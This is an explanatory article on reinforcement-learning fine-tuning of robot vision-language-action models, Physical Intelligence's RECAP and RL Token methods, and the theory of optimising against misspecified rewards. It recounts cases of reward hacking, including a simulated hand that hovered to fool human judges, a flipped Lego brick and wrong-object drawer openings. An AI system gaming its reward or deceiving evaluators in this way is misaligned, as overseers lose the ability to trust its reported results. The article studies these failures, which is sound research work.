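# Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of vision-language-action robot models and the return of reward misspecification

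## Robot policies, reinforcement learning and specification gaming

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers start with a vision-language model trained on web images and text, then train it further on recordings of people operating robots. Many now add reinforcement learning, in which the robot attempts a task repeatedly, each attempt earns a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The score is a proxy for what the developer wants, and the two can differ. Before VLAs existed, reinforcement learning had produced simulated robots that scored well without doing the job, which AI researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking.

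### From camera images to movements

Google announced RT-2, the first model to be called a VLA, in July 2023. Lee (2026) describes how it worked in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. The model received an instruction and a picture from the robot's camera, and returned a short string of numbers specifying where to move the gripper, how to turn it and how far to open it. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the cycle repeated, perhaps dozens of times for one task. Newer VLAs return many movements at once. Physical Intelligence's π0, for example, takes two or three camera images, the instruction and the current joint angles, and returns a "chunk" of 50 successive actions (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024, *π0*). At the model's top rate of 50 actions a second, a chunk covers one second of motion. Roboticists use the word policy for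 any rule that picks a robot's next actions from what it observes, so in a VLA the policy is the network itself.

Vision-language-action models are first trained to imitate demonstrations. For RT-2, workers steered 13 robots by remote control through more than 130,000 tasks over 17 months; for π0, Black and colleagues used over 10,000 hours of robot data. For the instruction "put the blue mug in the sink", a demonstration is a recording of a person guiding the arm to the mug, closing the gripper on the handle, carrying the mug across and lowering it. Training adjusts the network towards the action the operator chose at each moment of the recording. It doesn't check whether the network would get the mug into the sink on its own.

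A policy trained by imitation can at best match its demonstrations, as Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) note in *π*0.6*, so if the operators were slow and hesitant, the robot will be too.

It also suffers from compounding errors, a problem that *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces to 1988. If the arm drifts two centimetres wide of the mug and no operator ever made that mistake, the recordings hold no example of what to do next. The network's next action is then likely to be worse, which takes the arm even further from anything in the recordings. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions, such as joint angles, error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look well behaved. For a model that picks from a discrete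 list of actions, error grows at most polynomially. An error that grows by 5 per cent a step is about 130 times its original size after 100 steps, which take two seconds at 50 actions a second.

Engineers have several partial remedies. Chunks help by reducing how many decisions the network must make. A one-minute task holds 3,000 actions but only 60 decisions, if the robot carries out every chunk in full. Black and colleagues argue that polished demonstrations contain too few mistakes to teach recovery, so they pretrain on a broad, messier collection and finish on the polished one. A method called DAgger addresses the gap directly. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it, the learned policy runs, an expert supplies the correct action for each situation it got into, and the policy trains again on the enlarged data. These remedies make the robot copy its teachers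 more faithfully, but they do much less to make it faster or steadier than its teachers.

### Reward, value and the reference policy

Reinforcement learning requires a reward, a number that the training program assigns at each step of an attempt, but no operator to copy. For the mug task, the simplest reward is 1 at the last step if the blue mug is in the sink, and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of the rewards over an attempt, so here it is 1 or 0, and the average return over many attempts is the success rate. A recorded attempt is called a rollout, and a yes-or-no verdict on whether it succeeded is called a success label.

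A single number at the end of a minute's work gives no hint as to which of 3,000 actions deserved the credit. Many systems therefore train a second network, the value function, to predict from the present moment the return still to come. With the mug in view and the gripper empty it might predict 0.6, meaning that the policy succeeds from there six times in ten. The advantage of an action is the difference the action makes to this forecast. Amin and colleagues write it as

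A(oₜ, aₜ) = E[ rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + V(oₜ₊ₙ) ] − V(oₜ)

where o is what the robot observes, a the action, r the reward at each of the next n steps, V the value function, and E an average over what might happen. If a firm grip on the handle lifts the forecast from 0.6 to 0.8, the grip has an advantage of 0.2. If a clumsy nudge rolls the mug away and the forecast falls to 0.3, the nudge has an advantage of −0.3. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Physical Intelligence trains its robots on advantages of this kind, with a value function that learns from success labels.

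Developers rarely let the policy move wherever the reward pulls it. They keep it near a reference policy, which is the policy as it stood before the current round of reinforcement learning. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a) · ln[ π(a) / π_ref(a) ]

with the sum running over the possible actions. Say the reference policy lifts the mug by the handle nine times in ten and by the rim once in ten, and the new policy does each half the time. The divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Identical policies have a divergence of zero, and an action that the reference policy never takes makes it infinite. The regularised objective, which training tries to maximise, is then expected reward minus a charge for the distance:

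J(π) = E[return] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

The developer sets the weight of the KL penalty, β. At β = 0.1, the change of grip incurs a penalty of 0.05, so it is worthwhile only if it adds more than about five percentage points to the success rate. At β = 1, it would have to add 51 points. In the objective's exact solution, the new policy reweights the reference policy's actions according to how well they score. The penalty applies in the same way to every departure from the reference policy, whether it leads to a better grip or to a shortcut for collecting the reward.

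### When the score and the task come apart

Suppose the developer has no sensor in the sink and instead writes a rule that gives a reward of 1 whenever an overhead camera shows no mug on the counter. The robot can then earn the reward by putting the mug in the sink or by sweeping it onto the floor.

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call a reward misspecified whenever it fails to rank outcomes in the same order as the developers' real objective. The counter rule ranks sink and floor equally, so it is misspecified even if no robot ever breaks a mug. A misspecified reward may lead to specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended.

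Wang and colleagues credit Skalse and others with a stricter definition, under which reward hacking occurs only when training on the stand-in lowers performance on the real objective. This seems too narrow for robots. Suppose a white mug is beside the blue one, and training raises the share of attempts that end with the blue mug in the sink from 50 to 60 per cent, and the share that end with only the white one there from 10 to 20. Average performance has improved, but the robot now fetches the wrong mug twice as often because the score rewarded it. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this a wrong-object failure, in which the robot performs the instructed action on an object that the instruction did not name. In their example, a robot was told to open the middle drawer, and a current reward model (a trained network that scores an attempt from video and the instruction) scored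 an attempt that opened the upper drawer just as highly.

The older cases are cruder. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and set it on another. The arm learned nothing from a reward of 1 for a finished stack, because random movement almost never produces one. The team therefore added intermediate rewards, a practice known as reward shaping. The arm received 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the brick and 0.25 for having the brick at least 3 cm above the table, which the team assumed was possible only if the arm was gripping it. But the program measured the height from the wrong point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues explain that this point was on the underside, so tipping the brick over was enough to earn the reward. A clarification under the LessWrong copy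 of *Specification gaming* adds that the reward was the same at any height above 3 cm. The trained arm flipped the brick and did not stack it.

Popov and colleagues mention the flip in half a sentence, among the surprises they met while designing the reward, and do not say how often it happened. They list two others. Some arms learned a grip that made stacking impossible. Others never let go of the brick, because doing so stopped the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. The final policies still stacked the bricks in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 trials.

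In the other classic case, the reward came from people. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed human judges pairs of clips one or two seconds long, trained a reward model to predict which clip a judge would prefer, and trained the policy to maximise the model's predictions. A simulated hand trained this way to grasp an object learned instead to hover between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI's remedy was to add thick white lines to the scene so that the judges could see depth. Later retellings cite the paper for this case, but it comes from OpenAI's post announcing the research, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), and is not in the paper.

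### Where error enters a modern pipeline

Current systems take their reward from different sources. *TEMPO* (2026) lists three methods for VLAs, each with a different reward: a progress score from a learned model, a bare success signal, and a reward checked in a simulator. Error can enter through any of these rewards, through the people who provide the labels, or through the value function.

- The human label. Someone who watches a rollout through one camera may mark the mug as delivered when it is standing behind the sink. The hovering hand is an error of this kind, and it passed from the judges into the reward model.
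- The reward formula. Popov's brick belongs here, and so do the success checks that simulators run on the final position of the objects. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 ways to score robot behaviour, point out that a run can satisfy such a check exactly and still fail the task. A mug that reaches the sink by way of a broken glass passes.
- The learned reward model. It can be wrong even where its human judges were right, because it must score behaviour unlike anything in its training data. When Christiano and colleagues stopped collecting new comparisons after the start of training, some policies for the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring any, in rallies that went on indefinitely. In a robot example from *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained only on the verdicts of a vision-language model earned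 steadily more predicted reward on an assembly task that it never once completed.
- The value function. Even with perfect success labels, this network may have picked up that a gripper near the sink usually precedes success. Moving towards the sink then earns a positive advantage, mug or no mug.
- The simulator. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's faulty physics allowed. Some developers now use a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what the cameras will show after given actions. It can show the mug landing safely in the sink where a real one would have slipped.

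How much a reward model's errors matter depends on how its score is used. Wan and colleagues distinguish between scoring behaviour that arose independently of the score, as when ranking finished policies, and using the score to steer a search. If a reward model wrongly passes one attempt in a thousand, it misstates the success rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. But when the same model supplies the training reward, that attempt receives full reward and training produces more like it. Wan and colleagues therefore require a training reward to have no exploitable region at all, which is a much stricter standard than good average accuracy.

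### What pretraining might change

The policies controlling Popov's arm and OpenAI's hand began as untrained networks. Their first movements were random, and they had no bias toward the ordinary way of picking things up. A VLA instead starts from a pretrained prior. We can divide this prior into three parts, each of which would guard against a different kind of gaming.

A policy learns its habits of movement from demonstrations. One that has imitated thousands of human grasps seldom tips a brick over, so reinforcement learning seldom rewards that trick, and the KL penalty discourages it when it does occur. Good habits also let developers use simpler rewards. Popov and colleagues found that rewarding only a finished stack was enough when attempts began partway through a successful run, but not when they began from the start. Several current methods likewise train VLAs on only a success signal,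 which removes the intermediate rewards that went wrong in 2017. But habits offer little protection against fetching the white mug, since the reach and grip are the same as for the correct one.

The robot's ability to understand instructions comes largely from the vision-language model. Lee recounts how RT-2's developers set a Coke can beside photographs of three celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did, though she appeared nowhere in the robot training data. Reinforcement learning may not preserve this link between words and movements if the reward is the same for the wrong mug as for the one named in the instruction.

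The third part, knowledge of what people want, is the hardest to define precisely. A model trained on the web can probably explain why nobody wants a mug dropped into the sink from a height, even if neither the instruction nor the reward covers this. But that knowledge may not affect how the robot moves. Imitation trains the robot to copy what operators did, and reinforcement learning trains it to increase its score. Neither stage directly trains it to act on what the model could say about people's wishes.

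This raises two empirical questions. The first is whether reinforcement learning, with the rewards that robot developers now use, brings specification gaming back in policies that start from human demonstrations. The second is how much specification gaming the pretrained prior prevents, and which parts of the prior prevent it.

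## How Physical Intelligence trains robots from their own experience

In November 2025, Physical Intelligence, the company that built π0, described RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies"), its method for training VLAs by reinforcement learning. It published a revised paper at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026. Amin and colleagues used RECAP to train a model called π*0.6, with which two-armed robots folded laundry, assembled cardboard boxes and made espresso faster and more reliably than the robots did after training on demonstrations alone.

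If reinforcement learning brings specification gaming back, work like this is a reasonable place to look for it, because each robot practises long tasks hundreds of times in the real world. But the account comes from the developer, which has a lot to gain from good results. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, reported that the company was discussing a new funding round of at least $1 billion.

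### One round of practice

RECAP begins with two networks, a policy and a smaller value function, both built on Google's open vision-language model Gemma 3. Amin and colleagues train both on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. They then fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of one task, such as folding T-shirts, until it is good enough to practise.

In a round of practice, the robots attempt the task a few hundred times. Some attempts are fully autonomous. In others an operator watches, and takes over the controls when the robot makes a mistake. People then mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and the training program turns the verdict into a reward for every step:

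- 0 at the last step of a successful attempt
- −C_fail at the last step of a failed attempt, where C_fail is a large constant
- −1 at every other step

The robot acts 50 times a second, so a success that takes 100 seconds has a return of about −5,000. Because some tasks take much longer than others, the program rescales the values by the longest attempt each task allows, so that they lie between −1 and 0. The value function predicts how many steps remain until success, and outputs a very low value when it predicts failure.

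Amin and colleagues divide the possible returns into 201 bins and have the network predict a probability for each. The value is the average over the bins, weighted by probability. If a sleeve has caught under the shirt, the network might put 80 per cent on a return of −0.4 and 20 per cent on −1, for a value of −0.52. The training target for each moment in a recording is the return that followed, which the program can calculate once the attempt is over and labelled. Amin and colleagues accept that a more elaborate estimator could do better, but found this one simple and highly reliable.

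In Physical Intelligence's examples, the value function's forecast drops when a robot's left arm swings up and crumples a shirt it has already folded, and when a robot reaching into a fridge tips over a water filter. Harder cases involve a delay between the mistake and the failure. A robot may pick up an espresso machine's portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, at a slightly wrong angle and only get into trouble when it tries to insert it, but a good value function's forecast drops at the grasp.

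To compute an advantage, the program compares the forecast at one moment with the forecast 50 steps later. Amin and colleagues give the T-shirt task a limit of 200 seconds, or 10,000 steps. Suppose the forecast is −0.50, meaning 5,000 steps to go, and one second later it is −0.49. That second used up 50 steps, or 0.005 on the rescaled range, so

A = −0.005 + (−0.49) − (−0.50) = 0.005

The robot has made two seconds of progress in one second. If it had dropped the shirt and the forecast had fallen to −0.53, the advantage would have been −0.035, equivalent to losing seven seconds. If the robot progresses exactly as fast as predicted, the advantage is zero.

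The program then labels each action "Advantage: positive" if its advantage is above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The threshold differs from task to task. During pretraining, about 30 per cent of the demonstration data counts as positive. In the practice rounds, usually about 40 per cent of the robot's own attempts count as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, only about 10 per cent do, because good demonstrations of that task had produced policies that were reliable but slow.

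Finally, the developers train the policy on all the data, good and bad, with the phrase inserted just before the actions. The policy still learns by imitation, but it also learns which actions tend to follow each phrase. The developers leave the phrase out of 30 per cent of the training examples so that the policy can act without it. When they deploy the robot, they always supply "Advantage: positive".

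### Why asking for "positive" changes the behaviour

The reasoning behind this step is an application of Bayes' rule. Write I for the event that an action clears the threshold. Then

π_ref(a | I, o) = π_ref(a | o) · P(I | a, o) / P(I | o)

where π_ref is the reference policy, which here means whatever mixture of people and earlier policies produced the data. Suppose that in the recordings the gripper takes a shirt by the shoulder seam 40 per cent of the time and by the middle 60 per cent of the time. Seam grips clear the threshold in 60 per cent of cases and middle grips in 20 per cent. Overall, 36 per cent of grips are positive, and seam grips make up 24 of those 36 points. A robot prompted with "positive" will therefore take the seam about 67 per cent of the time.

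Amin and colleagues cite a proof that a policy reweighted in this way achieves at least as much expected reward as the reference policy. The policy can still get worse in ways the success label doesn't measure. The proof also assumes the advantages are known, but in practice a network estimates them. As with a KL penalty, an action that never appears in the data gets no weight, however highly it would have scored.

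Developers can strengthen the preference further at run time by exaggerating the difference between what the network does with the phrase and without it. The team found that strong settings pushed the robot to the edges of the behaviour it had learned and could make its movements overly aggressive, so they relied mainly on the threshold.

The handling of operator corrections also affects how far the policy can wander. When an operator takes over, the program marks every corrective action as positive, regardless of the value function. Without this rule, a slow and careful recovery might well count as negative, since the reward penalizes every step. Amin and colleagues assume, as DAgger does, that an expert's corrections are good. They admit that operators are not always optimal and that taking over mid-attempt is disruptive. In their view, corrections are for large mistakes, and the robot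 has to learn fine detail and speed from its own attempts.

The team's other choice is to retrain both networks from their pretrained checkpoints after each round, on all the data gathered for the task so far, rather than continue from the previous round's networks. They found that this avoids drift, and it should also stop small distortions in the networks from building up over rounds. It is less effective against distortions in the data. If the robots pick up an odd habit in the first round and people mark those attempts as successes, the recordings stay in the training set for the second.

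### Speed, quality and the success label

The reward depends only on whether the attempt succeeded and how long it took. In the T-shirt task, which has a limit of 200 seconds, a passable fold in 100 seconds has a return of −0.5, while a neater fold in 160 seconds has a return of −0.8. If a person marks both as successes, training will favour the actions that led to the quicker fold because its return is higher.

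People consider quality when they judge whether an attempt succeeded. For laundry, they check the fold and where the robot placed the item, and for boxes, they check for damage and whether the stack is stable. An espresso attempt fails if the robot spills the coffee or drops the portafilter. But the program receives only a yes or a no, so once an attempt is good enough to pass, the robot can earn more reward only by going faster.

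The developer also has to choose the size of the failure penalty, C_fail, which sets the trade-off between reliability and speed. Suppose a failure has a value of −1, the bottom of the rescaled range. A quick fold that passes with probability p then has an expected return of −0.5p − (1 − p), which beats the careful fold's −0.8 whenever p is above 0.4. On these numbers, a robot that botched half its quick folds would outscore a slow one that never failed. If a failure were instead worth −3, the quick fold would have to pass more than 88 per cent of the time to beat the careful one.

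Whether this amounts to gaming the reward depends on what the customer wanted. A commercial laundry may be happy with a passable fold in half the time, but someone who cares about creases would not be, and the reward reflects that difference only if the pass mark does. The 10 per cent threshold for T-shirts adds to the pressure for speed, because when nearly every attempt succeeds, the best tenth are presumably the fastest.

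### What the robots gained from practice

Amin and colleagues measure success rate and throughput (successes per hour). Their baseline is the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations but before practice.

| Task | To pass, the robot must | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | Fold and stack one item within 200 seconds | Two rounds of 300 autonomous attempts | Throughput up 50 per cent; success above 90 per cent |
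| Diverse laundry | Fold and stack one item within 500 seconds | 450 autonomous attempts, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Double espresso | Serve it within 200 seconds, with no serious mistake | One round: 414 autonomous attempts, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Box assembly | Build, label and stack a box within 600 seconds | Two rounds, each with 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections | Throughput fell, then doubled |
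| One T-shirt, collar up | Fold it with the collar centred and facing up within 200 seconds | Two rounds of 600 attempts | 97 per cent success |

The team trained the diverse-laundry policy on 11 kinds of clothing but tested it on button-up shirts, which are among the hardest. Diverse laundry was the only task in the main comparison with a final success rate below about 90 per cent.

The T-shirt result is the clearest evidence that the reward itself produces the improvement, because no operator intervened. The success rate passed 90 per cent after the first round. The second round mainly made the robots faster, as one would expect once most attempts succeed and the main way left to increase the reward is to finish sooner.

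In box assembly, throughput dropped after the first round even though the success rate rose, and it doubled only in the second. Most of the remaining failures were attempts that ran out of time. A single round can therefore improve one measure and worsen the other without any reward exploitation, and a developer who stopped after the first round might have drawn the wrong conclusion.

For the collar test, the team chose a starting position from which the earlier policy often folded the shirt incorrectly, and tightened the success label to require a centred collar facing up. Two rounds later, the robots met the new standard 97 per cent of the time. Changing the label changed the behaviour with relatively little data, which helps a developer who can say what a good fold looks like. But when behaviour follows the label this closely, there is no obvious reason to expect it to meet requirements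 that the label omits.

It is also unclear whether the robots learned only from autonomous practice. Both versions of the paper present the result that way, but an appendix to the 2025 version lists about 1,000 autonomous attempts and 658 with operator corrections for this experiment. If the corrections were used in training, some of the improvement is due to them.

The team also compared RECAP with two established methods for improving a policy using advantages, testing all three on folding T-shirts and shorts with the same data. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises or lowers the probability of each action according to its advantage, while limiting how far the policy can move in one update. It was stable only with a very tight limit, under which it performed poorly. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates the recorded actions but gives the better ones more weight, so much of the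 poorer data has little effect. Its policies had a reasonable success rate but were slow. Neither method improved much on the baseline. The comparison suggests that RECAP is better at earning this reward, which is slightly different from being better at folding shirts. A method that optimises a reward more effectively could also be better at exploiting its flaws.

The same caution applies to the main results. Success rate and throughput both depend on the same kind of human success labels as the reward. Throughput also accounts for speed, but so does the reward. If the robots had learned a fold that looked acceptable to human judges but came undone when someone picked it up, both measures would have risen. Detecting this would take a separate check, such as inspecting the clothes by hand, and the results do not include one. Amin and colleagues report no case of gaming, but a study that tracks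 only success and speed would be unlikely to find the subtler kinds.

The company also tested its robots' endurance in longer runs. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, another folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home, and a third assembled and labelled 59 boxes for chocolates in a factory. These runs make crude failures less plausible, since factory staff would notice boxes that fell apart. But they provide little evidence about whether the quality of the folding changed as the robot learned to work faster.

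### RL Token: practising the last millimetre

RECAP retrains a model with about five billion parameters after each round. In March 2026 the company published a lighter method for short, precise movements such as plugging in a cable. The method, described in *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), keeps the VLA fixed and trains two small networks, an actor that adjusts the VLA's movements and a critic that predicts how well an adjusted movement will turn out.

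The small networks need a compact description of what the robot sees. The team gets one by training an encoder to squeeze the VLA's internal image features into a single vector, the RL token, from which a decoder must be able to rebuild them. The actor then receives the token, the state of the robot's arms and the movements that the VLA proposes. It returns its own version of the next ten actions, a fifth of a second's worth. Training minimises

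L = −Q(x, a) + β · ‖a − ã‖²

where x is the compact description, ã is the VLA's proposal, a is the actor's version and Q is the critic's forecast. The second term is the anchor. It resembles a KL penalty, but it measures distance between movements and not between probabilities. Doubling the size of an adjustment quadruples the charge. This keeps the arm close to where the VLA would have put it, although with a plug and a socket, a millimetre can decide the outcome.

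A human operator gives the robot a reward of +1 when it completes the task and nothing otherwise. The operator also decides when the VLA should hand over to the small networks, ends the attempt, and can take the controls if the robot gets stuck. Unlike RECAP, this method has no penalty per step. It favors speed through a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that shrinks the reward for every step before it arrives, so an early success is worth more than a late one.

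Xu and colleagues tested the method on four tasks: driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a charger. Each took 400 to 1,000 practice attempts, or 15 minutes to five hours of robot time. After training, the robot completed the hardest part of each task up to three times faster. On a difficult screw insertion, its success rate rose from 20 to 65 per cent. On the Ethernet task, according to Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), the median attempt took 228 steps with the original VLA, 146 with a human operating the robot and 66 after training. At 50 steps a second, that is 4.6, 2.9 and 1.3 seconds. Half the trained robot's attempts were faster than the fastest human demonstration.

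Part of the gain came from a new technique. The original policy approached the port, backed off, readjusted and tried again. The trained one pushed straight in, and if the plug caught, it kept up the pressure and wiggled the connector until it slid in. No one had demonstrated this technique to the robot, and Xu and colleagues reasonably present it as a sign that reinforcement learning can go beyond imitation. It's also a small example of why the reward needs monitoring. The operator gives a +1 when the plug is in, so unless the operator also checks the port for wear, a wiggle that damages it earns the same reward as a gentle one.

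On the Ethernet task, performance fell more when the team removed the penalty that anchors the actor to the VLA (by setting β to zero) than when they removed any other component. When they kept the penalty but stopped showing the actor the VLA's proposals, training was slower, with more failures and occasional degenerate behaviour, though the policy eventually caught up. A rival method that holds the policy even closer to the VLA matched the success rate but gained much less speed. These experiments show that the pretrained policy makes learning more efficient. They don't test whether it prevents gaming, because an operator judged every attempt and it is easy to check whether a plug has been inserted, so the policy had little opportunity to game the reward.

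### What the company has released since

On its home page, Physical Intelligence presents only two of its releases from π*0.6 to October 2026 as reinforcement learning, π*0.6 itself and RL Token. Its main model since π*0.6 is π0.7, released in April 2026, whose own training is supervised. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained the model to imitate a very broad collection of recordings, including failures and the attempts that π*0.6 made during its reinforcement learning. They describe this as distilling the behaviour of the specialist π*0.6 models into one general model. Without further training on the individual tasks, π0.7 was competitive with π*0.6 on the espresso, box and laundry tasks, and had higher throughput on boxes and diverse laundry.

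The more interesting change is that each π0.7 recording can have labels for its length, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and any segment where the robot made a mistake. People supply the quality scores and mark the mistakes. At run time, the developers ask for a speed near the fastest 15 per cent of recordings for that task, a quality of 5 and no mistakes. This addresses the gap in the T-shirt example, because a quick, passable fold and a slower, neater one now have different labels, and the developers can ask for both speed and neatness.

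Although RECAP is called reinforcement learning and π0.7 supervised training, both train a model to imitate recorded actions with labels attached, and both give it the best label at run time. In RECAP, a learned value function assigns the label, so its mistakes directly affect training. In π0.7, the labels come from measured time and human annotators. Errors can still enter through the recordings. If π*0.6 learned a shortcut and an annotator scored it as a 5, π0.7 would learn it too.

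The quality scores could also help check whether reinforcement learning made π*0.6 faster but less neat, a check missing from the RECAP results. If the model's successful attempts scored lower on average after reinforcement learning than before, that would be evidence of this. The company's own annotators would still assign the scores, but the scores would at least be separate from the reward.

In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened its models to outside developers. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes an imitation process in which developers record demonstrations, fine-tune a model on them, try it out, and use the failures they see to guide the next batch of recordings. Early users include Actor, whose driverless wheel loader fills dump trucks at a commercial site in Utah, and Almond, whose robot smooths the edges of parts used in its own assembly. A person who watches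 the failures and chooses the next demonstrations can misjudge what is going wrong, but this process gives the policy no score to maximise.

### What limits gaming, and what may replace it

The strongest safeguard in both RECAP and RL Token is that people judge the outcomes. A person can mark an attempt as a failure for a reason that nobody wrote down in advance. OpenAI's hovering hand showed that people can be fooled, especially when they watch through a single camera, but someone standing beside the robot is harder to fool about a failure such as spilled coffee. Amin and colleagues nevertheless list the reliance on human labels, interventions and resets first among the things to improve, and Xu and colleagues suggest reward models and progress predictors as possible substitutes.

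A trick like the Lego flip would also rarely come up because the robots explore so little, trying only small random variations on what they already do and whatever operators show them. Amin and colleagues call their approach naive and see room for more sophisticated methods. Those would help robots find better techniques, and some would presumably lead them to more loopholes as well.

RECAP updates its networks in batches, which gives people a chance to catch errors. If the value function wrongly treats repeatedly smoothing the cloth as progress, the next policy will do more of it and run out of time. Human judges will mark those attempts as failures, and the value function will train on them before the policy changes again. Amin and colleagues say they chose batches for convenience and would like to update the networks while the robot works. RL Token already does this, at hundreds of updates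 a second, though an operator still judges every attempt.

Human judgement seems the most important of these limits to keep, and the hardest to keep at scale. Amin and colleagues expect that robots' own experience could become the largest source of training data as companies deploy more of them, and might eventually help them outperform people. A team of annotators can label a few hundred attempts per round, but thousands of robots working all day would produce far more than people could watch, so a model would have to supply most of the success labels.

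## What theory predicts when a pretrained policy is optimised against a flawed reward

A model that supplies success labels will get some wrong, often in the same way. If training finds the best policy under the regularised objective, a short formula shows which failures those errors make more common and how much the reference policy limits them. Other theorems describe when a KL penalty stops giving any protection, though some of their assumptions fit robots better than others.

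### How the optimum reweights the reference policy

Suppose every attempt ends in one of a few outcomes x, such as the blue mug in the sink, the white mug in the sink or a mug on the floor. Let p₀(x) be the outcome's probability under the reference policy, p(x) its probability under the new policy and r(x) its reward. Written for outcomes, the regularised objective is

J(p) = Σ p(x) r(x) − β Σ p(x) ln[ p(x) / p₀(x) ]

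The probabilities must also sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, an extra variable that enforces the constraint. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each p(x) is zero:

r(x) − β ( ln[ p(x) / p₀(x) ] + 1 ) + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every outcome, this rearranges to

p(x) = p₀(x) · exp( r(x)/β ) / Z

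where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Training multiplies each outcome's reference probability by the exponential of its reward divided by β, then renormalises. A small β means a weak penalty, so 1/β measures how hard training optimises. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

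Dividing the formula for one outcome by the formula for another removes Z:

p(x)/p(y) = p₀(x)/p₀(y) · exp( [r(x) − r(y)]/β )

If two outcomes earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same however strongly the policy is optimised. Suppose the reference policy puts the blue mug in the sink in 50 per cent of attempts and the white one in 10 per cent, and the success check accepts any mug. Blue remains five times as common as white, so once optimisation has eliminated every other outcome, the blue mug ends up in the sink in 83 per cent of attempts and the white one in 17 per cent.

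A robot chooses its actions, but chance also affects the outcome. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) gives the version of the formula for tasks with many steps and random results. In each situation, the policy reweights its actions according to the immediate reward plus the average value of what may follow. It can choose a firm grip more often, but it can't change the probability that the mug slips from that grip. The formula for whole outcomes is exact only when actions have predictable results, and otherwise it can overstate how much training changes the outcomes.

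### Which outcomes grow

Starting from the reference policy and turning up 1/β slightly, the share of an outcome c changes at the rate

d ln p(c) / d(1/β) = (mean reward of c) − (mean reward of all attempts)

An outcome therefore becomes more common when the attempts that end in it score above average, even if they score lower than successful ones. If most attempts are fumbles that score near zero, almost any behaviour that looks purposeful will score above average.

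Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general form of this rule for language models, where the failure is agreeing with a user's false belief. For any trait that an attempt either has or lacks, they find that

change in frequency = q(1 − q) · (M₁ − M₀) / Z

Here q is the trait's frequency under the reference policy, and M₁ and M₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over attempts with and without it. The factor q(1 − q) is about 0.12 for a trait with a frequency of 14 per cent and 0.001 for one that appears once in a thousand attempts, so the frequency of a rare trait changes slowly at first. The difference M₁ − M₀ can also change sign as optimisation gets stronger, because the exponential gives more and more weight to the highest scores. A few very high-scoring attempts can therefore make a trait spread under strong optimisation when it would have become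 rarer under weak optimisation. Shapira and colleagues show that sampling several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one amplifies traits in much the same way, without any training.

For robots, Luo and colleagues add that the average has to be taken over the attempts that training can exchange for the outcome in question. If a policy occasionally fumbles but training mostly affects which mug it picks up, white-mug deliveries grow only if they outscore blue-mug deliveries, and the fumbles don't matter. If training can also turn fumbles into deliveries, the fumbles lower the average and both kinds of delivery grow. Someone has to judge which case applies, so the rule is a little less automatic than it looks from the formula.

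### Two drawer policies

Realistic figures for the calculation below come from Luo and colleagues' experiments with a simulated drawer task. The robot had to open the middle drawer, and opening the upper one counted as a wrong-object failure. A reward model called Robometer scored the video of each attempt from 0 to 1 as a probability of success. The calculation uses two policies as they were before this training. It replaces each attempt's score with the mean for its class, so it ignores the spread of scores within a class.

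The first policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts, and these successes had a mean score of 0.64. Another 14.1 per cent of attempts were wrong-object failures, with a mean of 0.61, and the remaining 68.7 per cent were other failures, with a mean of about 0.18. Successes and wrong-object failures both scored well above the overall mean of 0.32. At 1/β = 2, the three multipliers are e^1.28, e^1.22 and e^0.36, or about 3.6, 3.4 and 1.4, and Z is 2.08.

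The second policy succeeded in 23.0 per cent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 16.6 per cent. The reward model gave these wrong-drawer attempts a higher mean score (0.70) than the successes (0.63). The rest scored about 0.13.

| Policy | 1/β | Successes | Wrong-object failures | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| First | 2 | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| Second | 0 | 23% | 17% | 60% |
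| Second | 5 | 45% | 46% | 10% |
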